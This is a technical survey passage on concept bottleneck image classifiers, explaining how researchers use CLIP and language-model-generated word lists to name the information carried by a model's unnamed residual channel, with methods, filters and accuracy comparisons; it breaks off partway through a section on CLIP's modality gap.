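# Naming what a concept bottleneck leaves out: matching residual information to words with vision-language models

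## Concept bottlenecks, image-text similarity and what the residual holds

A concept bottleneck model classifies an image in two stages. It scores the image on a list of named concepts, such as "whiskers" or "black wing", and then predicts the class from those scores alone. A person can see which concepts produced a prediction and change a score that looks wrong. If the list lacks something the task needs, the model loses accuracy. To recover it, many designs add a second route from image to class that doesn't use named concepts, usually called the residual. Since 2022, researchers have tried to describe the residual in words, mostly with models that compare images with text, so that they can add the missing concepts to the list.

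### The bottleneck and its labels

Classifiers that recognise things by their attributes go back at least to 2009, but *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the idea the form that later work builds on. A concept predictor g turns an image x into a small set of scores, and a label predictor h turns those scores into a label. The whole model is therefore h(g(x)), and h receives information about the image only through g.

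They tried it on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape, and on 36,369 knee x-rays, with ten clinical findings such as bone spurs. On the x-rays the bottleneck cost nothing: its error in grading arthritis was slightly lower than that of an ordinary network. On the birds it misclassified about 24% of images when the two stages learned separately and 20% when they learned together, against 17.5% for the ordinary network. (Learning together lets the concept scores drift towards whatever helps the class prediction, one source of leakage: class information that rides along in a score without being part of what the concept means.)

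The design is attractive because people can correct the concepts it uses. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can lower that concept's score, and the predicted severity changes with it. Koh and colleagues also noted that if a model has a "side channel" running directly from image to label, nobody can intervene on a single concept in isolation, because the side channel may still carry the information the correction was meant to remove.

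Concept bottlenecks are expensive to label because every training image needs an annotation for every concept. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that adding a concept later means collecting manual annotations for it. The list of concepts therefore tends to stay short and may leave things out.

How much a list leaves out has a standard measure. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, defined the completeness of a set of concepts as

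completeness = (best accuracy from the concept scores − chance) / (accuracy of the full model − chance).

A completeness of 1 means that the concept scores support predictions as accurate as the full model's, and 0 means that they do no better than guessing. Completeness is a property of the whole set of concepts and does not divide neatly among them, so a single missing concept can matter a great deal even when the list looks nearly full. Suppose the correct answer is whether an odd number of m independent yes-or-no features is present. All m features give a completeness of 1, but removing any one lowers it to 0, because the remaining m − 1 predict the answer no better than guessing.

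### Scoring concepts with CLIP

The labelling problem eased with CLIP, a pair of encoders that Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained on 400 million images and their captions from the internet. One encoder turns an image into a vector (its embedding), and the other does the same for text. Training raises the cosine similarity between an image and its own caption and lowers it for mismatched pairs. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors after each is scaled to length one. Any phrase can then serve as a rough detector for images whose embeddings lie close to its own. CLIP classifies images this way without further training, by comparing each one with short phrases containing the class names.

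In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) did the same with concepts instead of classes. "Post-hoc" means that the method converts an already trained network. The description below uses the notation of *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024).

1. Encode the name of each of N concepts with CLIP's text encoder and scale the result to length one. Stack these vectors w₁ to wₙ as the rows of a matrix W, the concept bank.
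2. Encode the image with CLIP's image encoder to get its embedding f, a vector of d numbers.
3. Take the dot products, c = W f. Each score cᵢ equals the length of f times the cosine of its angle to wᵢ, so it grows as the image points more nearly in the direction of the word.
4. Train a linear classifier on the scores. With a weight matrix A that has one row per class, the class scores are A c, plus a constant.

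Only the last step involves training, and it requires just class labels. On the bird photographs, Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that the original method needed about twenty times as many concept annotations to match a post-hoc model. In that experiment, the post-hoc model learned its concepts from small sets of labelled images.

Substituting step 3 into step 4 gives A W f, so the whole model is linear in the image embedding f. Its weights for class k are aₖ₁w₁ + aₖ₂w₂ + … + aₖₙwₙ, a linear combination of the concept embeddings. The usual uninterpretable baseline is a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained directly on f. Its class scores are V f, where V can take any value. A CLIP concept bottleneck is therefore a linear probe whose weights for each class must be a linear combination of concept embeddings.

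Any part of f at right angles to every wᵢ does not affect the concept scores, so the classifier cannot use it. The ResNet-50 version of CLIP, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues used, has 1,024-dimensional embeddings. A bank of 206 words can span at most 206 dimensions, so images may differ along at least 818 others without changing the scores. Many of those dimensions presumably carry nothing useful for a given task, but some evidently do.

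The method also depends on how well CLIP matches the concept words to images. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found CLIP reliable for everyday visual concepts like "red" or "thorns" but less reliable for specialist ones like "blue-whitish veil", a sign of melanoma. The method is therefore less useful in the fields where labels are most expensive.

### The gap, and how a residual closed it

The clearest figures come from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs sorted into 10 and 100 everyday classes. Yuksekgonul and colleagues drew their concept names from ConceptNet, a public graph of common-sense facts, which gave 206 words for CIFAR-10 and 527 for CIFAR-100. For comparison, they also built a bank of 170 concepts from labelled images.

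| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the image embedding | 0.888 | 0.701 |
| 170 concepts learned from labelled images | 0.777 | 0.520 |
| ConceptNet words scored by CLIP | 0.833 | 0.600 |
| The same words plus a residual classifier | 0.874 | 0.691 |

The words did better than the hand-labelled concepts but fell short of the probe by 5.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 10.1 points on CIFAR-100. With chance accuracy at 0.1 and 0.01, completeness is about 0.93 and 0.85. Both are low estimates, because completeness is defined by the best possible use of the scores, while the post-hoc model uses one linear classifier with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero.

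The last row is the hybrid model, PCBM-h. After training the concept classifier, Yuksekgonul and colleagues froze it and trained a second linear classifier R on the full image embedding to correct its mistakes, so that the class scores became A W f + R f. This recovered 0.041 of the missing 0.055 in accuracy on CIFAR-10 (about 75%) and 0.091 of 0.101 on CIFAR-100 (about 90%). None of the recovered accuracy is tied to a named concept, because R's weights (roughly 100,000 for CIFAR-100) apply to the raw dimensions of the embedding.

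When Shang and colleagues re-ran the comparison with somewhat different word lists, the residual closed about 88% of the gap on CIFAR-10 and 81% on CIFAR-100. The share therefore depends on the word list and the training, but remains large.

These shares don't reliably measure how much vocabulary is missing. R is computed from the whole embedding, including everything the words already cover. If R equalled V − A W, the hybrid would be exactly the linear probe, so it was almost bound to come close to it. Not everything that R repairs has to be a missing concept, either. Some of the gap may come from forcing most concept weights to zero. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) gives a clearer example with two yes-or-no concepts, where the correct answer is "exactly one of them is present". The two concepts fully determine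 the answer, but no linear classifier can compute it from them. A model with a linear final layer will therefore rely on its residual even though there is no missing concept to name.

The residual can also make it less effective to correct a model by editing its concepts. In ten tests, Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained models on images in which a class always appeared with a misleading concept, such as tables with a dog, and tested them on images without it. Deleting that concept from the class and rescaling the other weights raised accuracy by 9.3 points in the plain model but only 5.8 in the hybrid, probably because traces of the dog remained in R. When 30 volunteers chose which concepts to delete, however, the gains were almost equal, at 9.9 and 9.4 points. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also found that R mostly changed predictions that the concept model had made with low confidence, as a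 correction should.

The design does not guarantee such restraint. Debot and Marra measure how much a model depends on the residual, also called a "sidechannel" or "sidepath", by switching it off and counting how often the prediction stays the same. Models trained only for accuracy scored poorly on this measure. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) make a related complaint in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* that when a user corrects a concept, the residual usually stays the same, even if it holds information that the correction contradicts.

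Doing without a residual is seldom attractive either. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that removing the residual from a language model with a concept bottleneck lowered its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, from about 0.36 to 0.31. The developers kept the residual. If the residual has to stay, the obvious next step is to try naming what it contains.

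### Three things called "residual"

Work on naming uses the word for three different objects. All of them fit the notation above.

- A residual classifier is the matrix R in A W f + R f. It reads the full image embedding, as in PCBM-h, and has a separate weight for every class and every dimension.
- Residual vectors are a small set of D learned directions, the rows of a matrix U, which sit beside the words as if they were extra concepts. The class scores are A W f + B U f, where B holds the class weights for the new directions. Shang and colleagues introduced this form.
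- Residual weights are what remains of a classifier after concept embeddings have done their best to rebuild it. For class k, with trained weights vₖ, they are rₖ = vₖ − (aₖ₁w₁ + … + aₖₙwₙ), where the coefficients a make rₖ as short as possible. This is the sense in Tan, Zhou and Chen (2024), in *Explain via Any Concept*.

These differences determine what a name could refer to. A residual classifier is one large block of weights with no natural unit to name. With residual vectors, each direction is a natural unit. Everything unnamed has to pass through D numbers per image, and each number comes from a single direction that might correspond to a word. But training chooses the directions for their joint effect on accuracy, so an individual direction need not match anything people have a word for. The directions may also overlap with concepts already in the bank.

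Residual weights cannot overlap in that way. The coefficients come from a least-squares fit, so rₖ is orthogonal to every concept embedding in the bank and responds only to the part of the image that the existing words miss. However, each class has only one such vector, and it may well combine several missing concepts.

### The naming problem in steps

Whichever residual a method starts from, the task has much the same outline.

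1. Gather candidates. Collect a large list of words, the candidate bank, and encode each one with the text encoder.
2. Score them. Compare each candidate's embedding with the residual direction, most simply by cosine similarity.
3. Filter. Throw out words that repeat a concept already in the bank, give away the class name or describe nothing visible.
4. Add. Append the embedding of the winning word to W as a new row, so that every image gets a score for it.
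5. Refit. Train the classifier again on the longer list, work out what is still unexplained, and go back to scoring if too much is left.

The fourth step replaces the learned direction with the embedding of a word. The two are rarely identical, so any information in the direction that the embedding lacks is lost again or stays in the remaining residual.

Refitting shows whether the new word helps the classifier, but it is much weaker evidence that the word was the right name. The reason follows from an observation by Shang and colleagues. Multiplying f by W is a linear operation, and once W contains d linearly independent directions it is reversible, so a classifier can reconstruct the entire embedding from the concept scores. With ResNet-50 CLIP, any 1,024 words would be enough, provided their embeddings are linearly independent. A bank of irrelevant nouns that met this condition would match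 the linear probe and have a completeness of 1, but its explanations would not be informative. Short lists are safer, but a milder form of the problem begins with the first added word, because any word that points in a new direction gives the classifier a little information from the embedding that it did not have before.

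## Where candidate names come from: knowledge graphs, language models and fixed word lists

In 2022 and 2023, researchers made their list of concept words once, before training, and then cut it down. The remaining words became the concept bank, and the classifier could use only those. Researchers were not yet trying to name a residual. Later methods reused these lists, or the procedures for making them, to supply candidates for the words a model still lacked.

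### Lists built around class names

The 206 and 527 words in the CIFAR experiments came from ConceptNet, a graph that stores facts as pairs of terms joined by a relation. Yuksekgonul and colleagues looked up each class name and kept the terms joined to it by the relations hasA, isA, partOf, HasProperty or MadeOf. The search returned "whiskers" and "sharp claws" for "cat", "bumper" and "roof" for "truck", and "animal" and "canine" for "dog". It returned 822 terms for a third dataset with only 20 classes of everyday objects, so the length of the list depends on how much ConceptNet records about a class as well as on the number of classes.

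Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced the graph with GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. They used three prompts for each class. For the class "scuba diver", one prompt was for "the most important features for recognizing something as a" scuba diver, another was for the things most commonly seen around one, and the third was for superclasses of the word. Each prompt included two worked examples, such as a goldfish with its "bright orange color". They ran each prompt twice and merged the answers, which for "scuba diver" included "a wet suit", "flippers" and "a diving tank".

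They also built the same model from ConceptNet terms to see how much the source mattered. On four of five datasets, GPT-3's list was better by only 0.1 to 1.5 points. On the bird photographs, the ConceptNet model got 2.19% of images right, against 74.31% for GPT-3's list, because ConceptNet has nothing useful on names like "Groove billed Ani". Splitting a long name into single words, as they did with "great white shark", helps only if those words describe the animal.

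*Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) presents LaBo, a method that collects far more text. GPT-3 writes 500 sentences about each class from five templates, which cover what the class looks like, its appearance, its colour, its pattern and its shape. A smaller language model then cuts the sentences into phrases, so that "The hen is brown and has a white chest" becomes "brown" and "white chest". Finally, a script removes class names. It turns "leaves of the orange dahlia" into "leaves of the flower" and deletes "a cake made of carrot" because the phrase contains every word of "carrot cake".

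### The filters of Label-free CBM

GPT-3's raw answers are very repetitive, so Oikarinen and colleagues pass them through five filters. They list every phrase deleted from the initial 177 for CIFAR-10.

| Filter | Deletes a phrase if | Deletions from the CIFAR-10 list | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | it has more than 30 characters | "white spots on the fur (in some cases)" and two others | 174 |
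| Closeness to a class name | its text similarity to any class name is above 0.85 | "a cat", "cars", "vehicle", "animal", "truck driver" and five others | 164 |
| Duplication | its text similarity to another phrase on the list is above 0.9 | "4 wheels" (the list has "four wheels"), "the ocean" (it has "the sea") and eight others | 154 |
| Weak activation | its average CLIP score on its five best-matching training images is below 0.25 | "legs", "long legs", "passengers", "a mechanic" and three others | 147 |
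| Failure to be learned | its trained detector agrees too little with CLIP (below 0.45) | "a bed", "a coffee mug", "a crew", "a house", "a wheel" | 142 |

Text similarity here combines CLIP's text encoder with a general-purpose sentence encoder. The activation threshold is the only threshold that varies between datasets. It is higher for the birds (0.26) and for two large collections of sharper photographs (0.28) than for CIFAR, because CLIP gives CIFAR's small, blurry images lower scores.

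The last filter removes phrases whose detectors agree too little with CLIP on held-out images. A label-free model can start from any image network, not just CLIP, so each phrase needs its own detector, a linear function of that network's features. Training pushes the detector's output to rise and fall with CLIP's scores for the phrase across the training images. Oikarinen and colleagues measure agreement by standardising both sets of scores, cubing them so that the strongest matches count most, and taking the cosine similarity, with a cutoff of 0.45.

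The filters make explanations readable, which is their purpose. Without them, the three largest weights for the class "automobile" went to "cars", "car" and "a car". The filters have little effect on accuracy. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, they cut the list from 9,087 phrases to 4,380, and switching off any one of four filters changed accuracy by at most 0.04 points. Switching off the duplication filter instead lowered accuracy by about a point, perhaps because the optimiser struggled with the longer list. Accuracy is therefore almost no help in setting the thresholds, and Oikarinen and colleagues chose them mainly by trial and error.

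Some of the deletions look like mistakes. CIFAR-10 has classes for deer and horses, yet "legs" failed the activation test. One of the prompts asks for superclasses, but the filters then delete "animal" because it is too close to "dog" and "vehicle" because it is too close to "automobile". A later search of this list for what separates animals from vehicles could not return either word.

Papers from 2025 and 2026 still use this recipe, at least in part. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) keeps both similarity thresholds. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) runs two of the prompts through GPT-4, and *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses the prompts and filters with a later version of GPT-3.5. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues, 2025) also finds its concepts this way, then arranges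 them in a causal graph.

However, the same procedure produces a different list each time it is run. When Oikarinen and colleagues regenerated their ImageNet concepts, they got 4,380 instead of 4,523. Accuracy was almost the same, but the explanations for individual images used noticeably different concepts.

### How LaBo chooses its phrases

LaBo has hundreds of phrases for each class and by default keeps 50. Even with only 500 to choose from, there are more than 10⁶⁹ ways to pick 50, so Yang and colleagues needed a score for whole subsets and a quick way of finding a good one. If S is the set of candidates for one class and K the subset to keep, the score is

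score(K) = α · Σ D(c) + β · Σ max cos(s, c).

The first sum runs over the phrases c in K. The second adds up the cosine similarity between each candidate s in S and its closest phrase in K. The weights α and β balance the two terms.

D(c) is the discriminability of a phrase, meaning how unevenly it matches the classes. Each class's share pᵢ is the phrase's average CLIP similarity to that class's training images, divided by the sum of these averages over all N classes. D(c) = Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is 0 when one class has the whole share and −log N when all classes match equally well. "Brown" should therefore score lower than "black-and-white striped fur", which GPT-3 wrote about badgers. The formula does not check which class has the large share, so it relies on the phrase having come from a prompt about the right class.

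The second term, coverage, discourages repetition. Suppose the candidates for "horse" are "long mane", "flowing mane" and "hard hooves", and the two mane phrases have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.2 to "hard hooves". Keeping only "long mane" gives a coverage of 1 + 0.9 + 0.2 = 2.1. Adding "flowing mane" raises it by only 0.1, while adding "hard hooves" raises it by 0.8. "Flowing mane" would also have given 2.1 if chosen first, so it adds little here only because a near-synonym is already on the list.

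A function with such diminishing returns is submodular, meaning that adding an item to a set never gains more than adding it to a smaller set inside that one. The discriminability term is submodular because a phrase contributes the same D(c) whatever else is in K, and a weighted sum of submodular functions with non-negative weights is also submodular. This is why a greedy search works well. The search starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the phrase that raises the score most, until there are 50. An early choice can make later phrases less valuable but never more valuable, so the search cannot miss a pair of phrases that are worthless separately but excellent together. If the score also never falls as the set grows, a theorem from 1978 guarantees that the greedy result reaches at least 63% of the best possible score. D(c) is negative and lowers the score, but adding log N to every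 D(c) fixes this without changing which subset scores highest, because K always ends up with 50 phrases.

With one training image per class, this selection averaged 63.0% accuracy over 11 datasets, compared with 59.2% for random phrases. Choosing the phrases with the highest CLIP similarity to the class gave only 54.6%, probably because the closest phrases tend to mean the same thing. With all the training images, the three methods were within one percentage point of each other.

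The source of the phrases made just as little difference when there was plenty of data. On ImageNet, phrases from Wikipedia, the dictionary WordNet, GPT-3 and a version of GPT-3 with 1/65 of the parameters all gave about 84% accuracy.

Selection had a price, though. Yang and colleagues asked people to look at the ten images that CLIP matched most strongly with a phrase and pick those it described. For randomly selected phrases they picked 22.5% of the images on average, and for LaBo's selection only 14.1%. More specific phrases separate the classes better, but CLIP seems to find them harder to recognise. (Both figures are low partly because some of the datasets have tiny images.)

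### Words from annotated images and captions

Other lists start from words people have used to describe pictures. *Visual Genome* (2016) introduced a large set of photographs in which crowd workers marked objects, described their attributes and recorded the relations between them. These annotations form a scene graph for each photograph, with objects such as "child" and "helmet" as nodes and relations as links. *Neural Motifs* (2017) sorts the dataset's most common objects into types. Parts such as "arm", "tail" and "wheel" make up a quarter of all labelled instances, and artefacts such as "basket" and "fork" make up another 16%.

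Shang and colleagues built their candidate bank from the nouns and adjectives in these scene graphs. They wanted words that CLIP can recognise. They considered CLIP's training data the most direct source, but found scene graphs suitable because each node is a single visual concept. The bank must also include their starting concepts, which come from ConceptNet and a general library.

Captions supply a much broader vocabulary. In *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) wanted to express any CLIP embedding, for any task, as a short weighted sum of words. They counted words in the captions of LAION-400M, a public dataset on which many versions of CLIP were trained, and kept the 10,000 most common single words and the 5,000 most common two-word phrases. Typical entries are "coffee", "silver" and "birthday party". Before choosing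 these, they removed captions with sexual or otherwise unsuitable content, entries with a similarity above 0.9 to another entry, and phrases that CLIP represents almost exactly as the average of their two words.

The argument for choosing words by how often they appear in captions is that nobody has to decide in advance what matters. A language model's list reflects that model's knowledge and biases, whereas common caption words are the ones CLIP had the most opportunity to learn, along with any prejudices and errors in the captions. But choosing by frequency tends to exclude specialist terms, and a two-word limit excludes "great white shark" as a single entry.

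*Zero-shot Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yamaguchi, Nishida and colleagues, 2025) has the largest concept bank. The team extracted about 20 million noun phrases from four caption datasets and filtered them down to 5.12 million, using rules based on those of Label-free CBM. No classifier could train on so many concepts at once, so the method retrieves the 2,048 phrases closest to each image and finds a sparse combination of them that reconstructs the image's embedding. For a photograph of a white terrier, the selected phrases included "white wheaten dog", "modern sofa" and "cosy doggy jumper".

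Yamaguchi and colleagues then ran the same method on ImageNet with different phrase banks. About 4,000 GPT-3 phrases written for ImageNet's own classes gave an accuracy of 59.2%. Accuracy rose to 61.5% with 45,000 phrases from one small caption dataset, 62.4% with 186,000 from another, and 62.7% with all 5.12 million. Most of the improvement had appeared by 45,000 phrases. Size and source changed together, so the GPT-3 list may have done worse as much because of its style as because of its length.

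Large banks also contain many near-duplicates. The top ten phrases for an image had an average similarity of 0.74 without the sparsity penalty, compared with 0.56 with the penalty, and without it several would be variations on "dog coat".

### How the lists differ

| Source of the words | Collected by | Typical entry | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptNet | Yuksekgonul and colleagues | "whiskers" | 527 for CIFAR-100 |
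| GPT-3, short answers | Oikarinen and colleagues | "made of rope or string" | 824 for CIFAR-100, about 4,500 for ImageNet |
| GPT-3, sentences cut into phrases | Yang and colleagues | "black-and-white striped fur" | 50 per class, so 5,000 for CIFAR-100 |
| Frequent caption words | Bhalla and colleagues | "birthday party" | 15,000 for any task |
| Noun phrases in captions | Yamaguchi and colleagues | "white wheaten dog" | 5.12 million for any task |

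The first three lists grow with the number of classes and need rebuilding for each new task, while the caption lists and the scene-graph words do not depend on the classes.

Long phrases make explanations harder to read. *V2C-CBM* (2025) points out that a phrase may contain several attributes, so a high score does not show which of them the model used. If "large head with short, curved horns" matches an image, the horns may not have contributed to the score. V2C-CBM therefore uses common words. Short words are less specific, however. "Horns" does not distinguish a water buffalo from a goat, so the classifier has to combine it with other words.

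The lists also differ in how much classes share entries. LaBo gives each class its own 50 phrases and favours those that match few other classes. *Interpretable Zero-shot Learning with Infinite Class Concepts* (2025), which must recognise classes absent from its training images, also selects for transferability. One of its most important concepts, "small dorsal fin", applies to killer whales, blue whales and dolphins. Shared phrases seem better for naming a residual vector, because the vector contributes to every class's score and a phrase that fits only one species is unlikely to describe the vector's effect on the others.

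### Descriptions that no image can show

A language model given only a class name generates descriptions based on what people write about that class, and much of that is not about appearance. For example, bird guides describe songs because birdwatchers use them to tell species apart. "A loud, harsh cry" is therefore a reasonable answer to a question about recognising a bird, but it does not help classify a photograph.

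The phrases in LaBo's final lists vary. The three most heavily weighted concepts for the arctic tern include "breeds in greenland, iceland, and northern russia", those for a kind of benign skin growth include "generally not painful", and those for one daisy include "named after the city of barberton". Human raters judged 4.8% of LaBo's top concepts to be non-visual and another 8% to be nonsensical.

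Ambiguous names also cause some errors. When given the flower names "bishop of llandaff" and "bird of paradise", GPT-3 wrote about a bishop and about birds. Yang and colleagues reduced such mix-ups by adding the word "flower" to the prompt.

The zero-shot study that found "small dorsal fin" explicitly requested visual descriptions but still received non-visual ones. Standard filters also miss some. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* lists phrases that remain in the filtered bird vocabularies of three methods, including "loud, rasping voice" and "a Mohs hardness of 10" in Label-free CBM and "song is a trill" in LaBo.

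This probably happens because CLIP has an embedding for any phrase, whether or not it describes something visible. Captions that mention a harsh cry probably accompany pictures of gulls and crows, so the phrase can match those birds well enough to pass the activation filter. The test of whether a detector has learned its phrase cannot correct this, because it uses CLIP's scores as the standard. The phrase may even improve accuracy by serving as a proxy for "crow". That is leakage, and it makes the explanation misleading, because readers would think the model had detected a sound.

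### Screening for visibility

Since 2023 several pipelines have added their own checks on candidate names. *Concept Bottleneck with Visual Concept Filtering for Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2023) gives every phrase a visual activation score, which estimates whether the phrase carries visual information, and uses the score in a submodular selection like LaBo's. Adding the score consistently improved accuracy. V2C-CBM uses unlabelled images to remove non-visual and irrelevant words from its vocabulary.

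VLG-CBM, a method from 2024, goes further by looking for each concept in the picture. It uses an object detector that accepts any phrase as a query, and drops concepts for which the detector provides no visual support (Du, Dou and colleagues, *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model*, 2025). Its bird vocabulary still contained "a loud caw" and "a trackpad or mouse" after this filtering, so the detector can evidently return a box even for a sound. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) proposes names from descriptions of images, has a language model rate them, and keeps only those that score above 6.

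Strict screening may also remove useful concepts. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, object that lists restricted to what a detector can locate leave out context and abstract relations, which often matter for understanding a scene. They prefer to let an expert or a language model write the list freely and then test it as a whole, before any training:

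1. Compute the similarity of every image to every concept, and standardise the scores.
2. Turn each image's scores into shares that add up to one, with the softmax function.
3. Calculate the entropy of the shares, which is low when a few concepts stand out and high when all fit about equally well.
4. Average over all images. A second version first averages the scores within each class, to test whether the concepts suit the classes as well as the pictures.

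A low value suggests a relevant list. The test is useful because even random strings of letters can give high accuracy, but it cannot identify individual bad phrases. The entropy of K shares can be as high as log K, so comparisons make most sense between lists of similar length.

In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) return to human annotation, with experts labelling the concepts in as little as 1% of the images. For each concept, a statistical model called a Gaussian process then predicts labels for other images from labelled ones with similar embeddings. It also estimates how uncertain each prediction is, and these estimates help decide which concepts to label next. The resulting concept scores were more accurate than those of models that rely on a vision-language model alone.

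This refines what the model measures for each word but doesn't change the list of words. Experts labeling photographs would presumably notice that a "loud, rasping voice" can't be seen, but someone would still have to replace the phrase with a better one.

### When the right word is not on the list

A method that looks up names in a candidate bank can only return words from that bank. Oikarinen and colleagues found that some of their ImageNet model's errors came from missing concepts. For example, the model mistook a barn spider for a European garden spider because none of its roughly 4,500 concepts was enough to tell the two apart. The researchers noted that adding concepts could often fix such errors, but did not try it because it would have required retraining the detectors and the final layer.

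Du and colleagues have since reduced the training that step requires. In their model, a small network computes each concept's class weights from its text embedding. A user can therefore replace the whole list, for example with one from a newer language model, and adapt the model with only one pass through the training data, though the new list must still contain the right word.

A similarity search returns the closest entry in the candidate list even when none fits well, unless the method sets a minimum similarity, so the result doesn't show when a suitable name is missing. Even a perfect search of ConceptNet's terms for the bird classes would have found almost nothing relevant.

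A bank of five million phrases has fewer such gaps, but it still has some. Oikarinen and colleagues mention snake species that differ only in fine patterns that are hard to describe in words, and a caption dataset is unlikely to contain a phrase for a pattern nobody has named.

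## Matching a direction to a word by similarity

From mid-2023, some researchers trained a small set of vectors to classify the images well, then looked up the nearest word for each vector. Previously, the words were chosen first and a classifier was trained on them. The list of candidate words could now be very large, because the search would pick only a few of them. This assumes that a vector and a word close together in CLIP's space also pick out the same images, which the training doesn't guarantee.

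### Learned vectors and their nearest words

In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) first compared GPT-3's descriptions with random strings of one to five English words on the bird photographs. The random strings did just as well as the descriptions in lists of 512 entries, which is also the number of dimensions in the embeddings they used, and nearly as well in lists of 256. The random strings fell far behind only in short lists of about 64, so Yan and colleagues looked for the best short list.

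1. Ask GPT-3 for useful visual features of each class, and encode the answers with CLIP's text encoder. These form the candidate bank.
2. Create K vectors with as many dimensions as the embeddings. Score the images on them, and train the vectors together with a linear classifier.
3. Go through the vectors in order. Give each one the candidate with the highest cosine similarity that no earlier vector has taken.
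4. Discard the vectors, score the images on the K chosen candidates and train a new linear classifier.

Training for accuracy alone can carry the vectors far from any text, so step 2 includes a penalty on their Mahalanobis distance from the candidates. For a vector e this is

D(e) = √((e − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (e − μ)),

where μ is the mean of the candidates' embeddings and S is their covariance matrix. A move counts as long if it goes in a direction in which the candidates hardly vary. The distance is zero at μ, so the penalty pulls vectors towards the candidates as a group and not towards any particular one.

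With 32 attributes for 200 bird species, the method got 60.27% of the images right. LaBo needed 200 attributes to reach 60.93%. The table compares the method with other ways of choosing attributes from the same bank.

| Attributes chosen | Birds, 8 attributes | Birds, 32 attributes | CIFAR-100, 32 attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest to the learned vectors | 31.67% | 60.27% | 66.30% |
| At random | 7.02% | 40.58% | 64.34% |
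| Nearest to cluster centres of the bank | 16.83% | 32.76% | 64.41% |
| Nearest to the bank's main directions of variation | 6.52% | 35.83% | 64.99% |
| Highest average CLIP score | 4.73% | 18.00% | 62.79% |

Learning the vectors first greatly improved accuracy on the birds. On CIFAR-100, 32 randomly drawn attributes came within two points of those chosen this way, so accuracy there is poor evidence for any particular choice of words. The penalty helped only with longer lists. On the birds, it raised accuracy from 55.88% to 60.27% with 32 attributes but slightly lowered it with 8 or 16.

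The eight attributes chosen for the birds look like sensible names. They cover most of the body, and one of them, a bright red head and breast, fits the northern cardinal and the vermilion flycatcher. But the accuracy figures don't test whether each word matches the vector it replaced, because step 4 refits the classifier.

### Snapping vectors to words during training

*Learning Interpretable Queries for Explainable Image Classification with Information Pursuit* (Kolek, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2023) makes that replacement at every step of training instead of at the end. Information pursuit classifies an image by asking a series of questions about it, as in the game twenty questions. One network, the querier, takes the answers so far and selects the next question, such as whether the picture shows wings. Another network, the classifier, predicts the class from the answers. To get the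 answers, the method rescales CLIP's similarities between the image and all K questions to run from 0 to 1 and counts anything above 0.5 as "yes".

Earlier versions had a fixed list of questions, but Kolek and colleagues learned the list using a bank of about 300,000 short phrases written by language models.

1. Start with K vectors and replace each one with the nearest text embedding in the bank.
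2. Hold these questions fixed and update the querier and the classifier four times.
3. Hold the two networks fixed and update the vectors once.
4. Find the nearest text embeddings again and return to step 2.

Moving a vector slightly usually doesn't change which phrase is nearest, so the snapping step has no useful gradient. Kolek and colleagues used a standard workaround, the straight-through estimator, which calculates the gradient for the phrase's embedding and applies it to the vector. Over many updates, the vector can move until another phrase becomes the nearest and the question changes.

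The alternation in steps 2 and 3 matters because the querier selects questions by their position in the list. If the question in position 17 changes from "reins" to "zebra stripes", what the querier has learned about position 17 no longer applies. Updating everything at once lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.12% to 87.00% but made almost no difference on CIFAR-100.

Snapping keeps every question readable, but it usually costs some accuracy.

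| Dataset | Questions per image | Snapped to phrases | Free vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 95.12% | 97.42% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 75.20% | 79.93% |
| Birds | 100 | 74.52% | 77.54% |
| 100 ImageNet classes | 50 | 83.99% | 84.92% |
| Car models | 100 | 82.39% | 82.06% |

On most of these datasets, using yes-or-no answers lowered accuracy more than snapping directions to words did. With graded scores instead, accuracy on the bird dataset rose to 81.65%. Kolek and colleagues kept the yes-or-no answers because graded scores leak information beyond whether the concept is present.

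Some of the learned questions are odd. During training, "reins" became "mustang" and then "zebra stripes shining", and "wide mouth" ended as "freight maul". For a photograph of a jellyfish, the answers for "spaghetti-like strands", "UFO" and "anemone" were all "yes". The strands describe the tentacles, and the bell looks somewhat like a UFO, but a jellyfish is not an anemone. Like the bird calls in earlier vocabularies, such phrases can help separate the classes without describing anything in the picture.

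### The gap between images and words

Both methods train their vectors on images but measure their distances to text embeddings. In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy completely separate regions of the shared space, and called this the modality gap. For 5,000 captioned photographs, the centres of the two groups were 0.82 apart, with all embeddings on a sphere of radius one.

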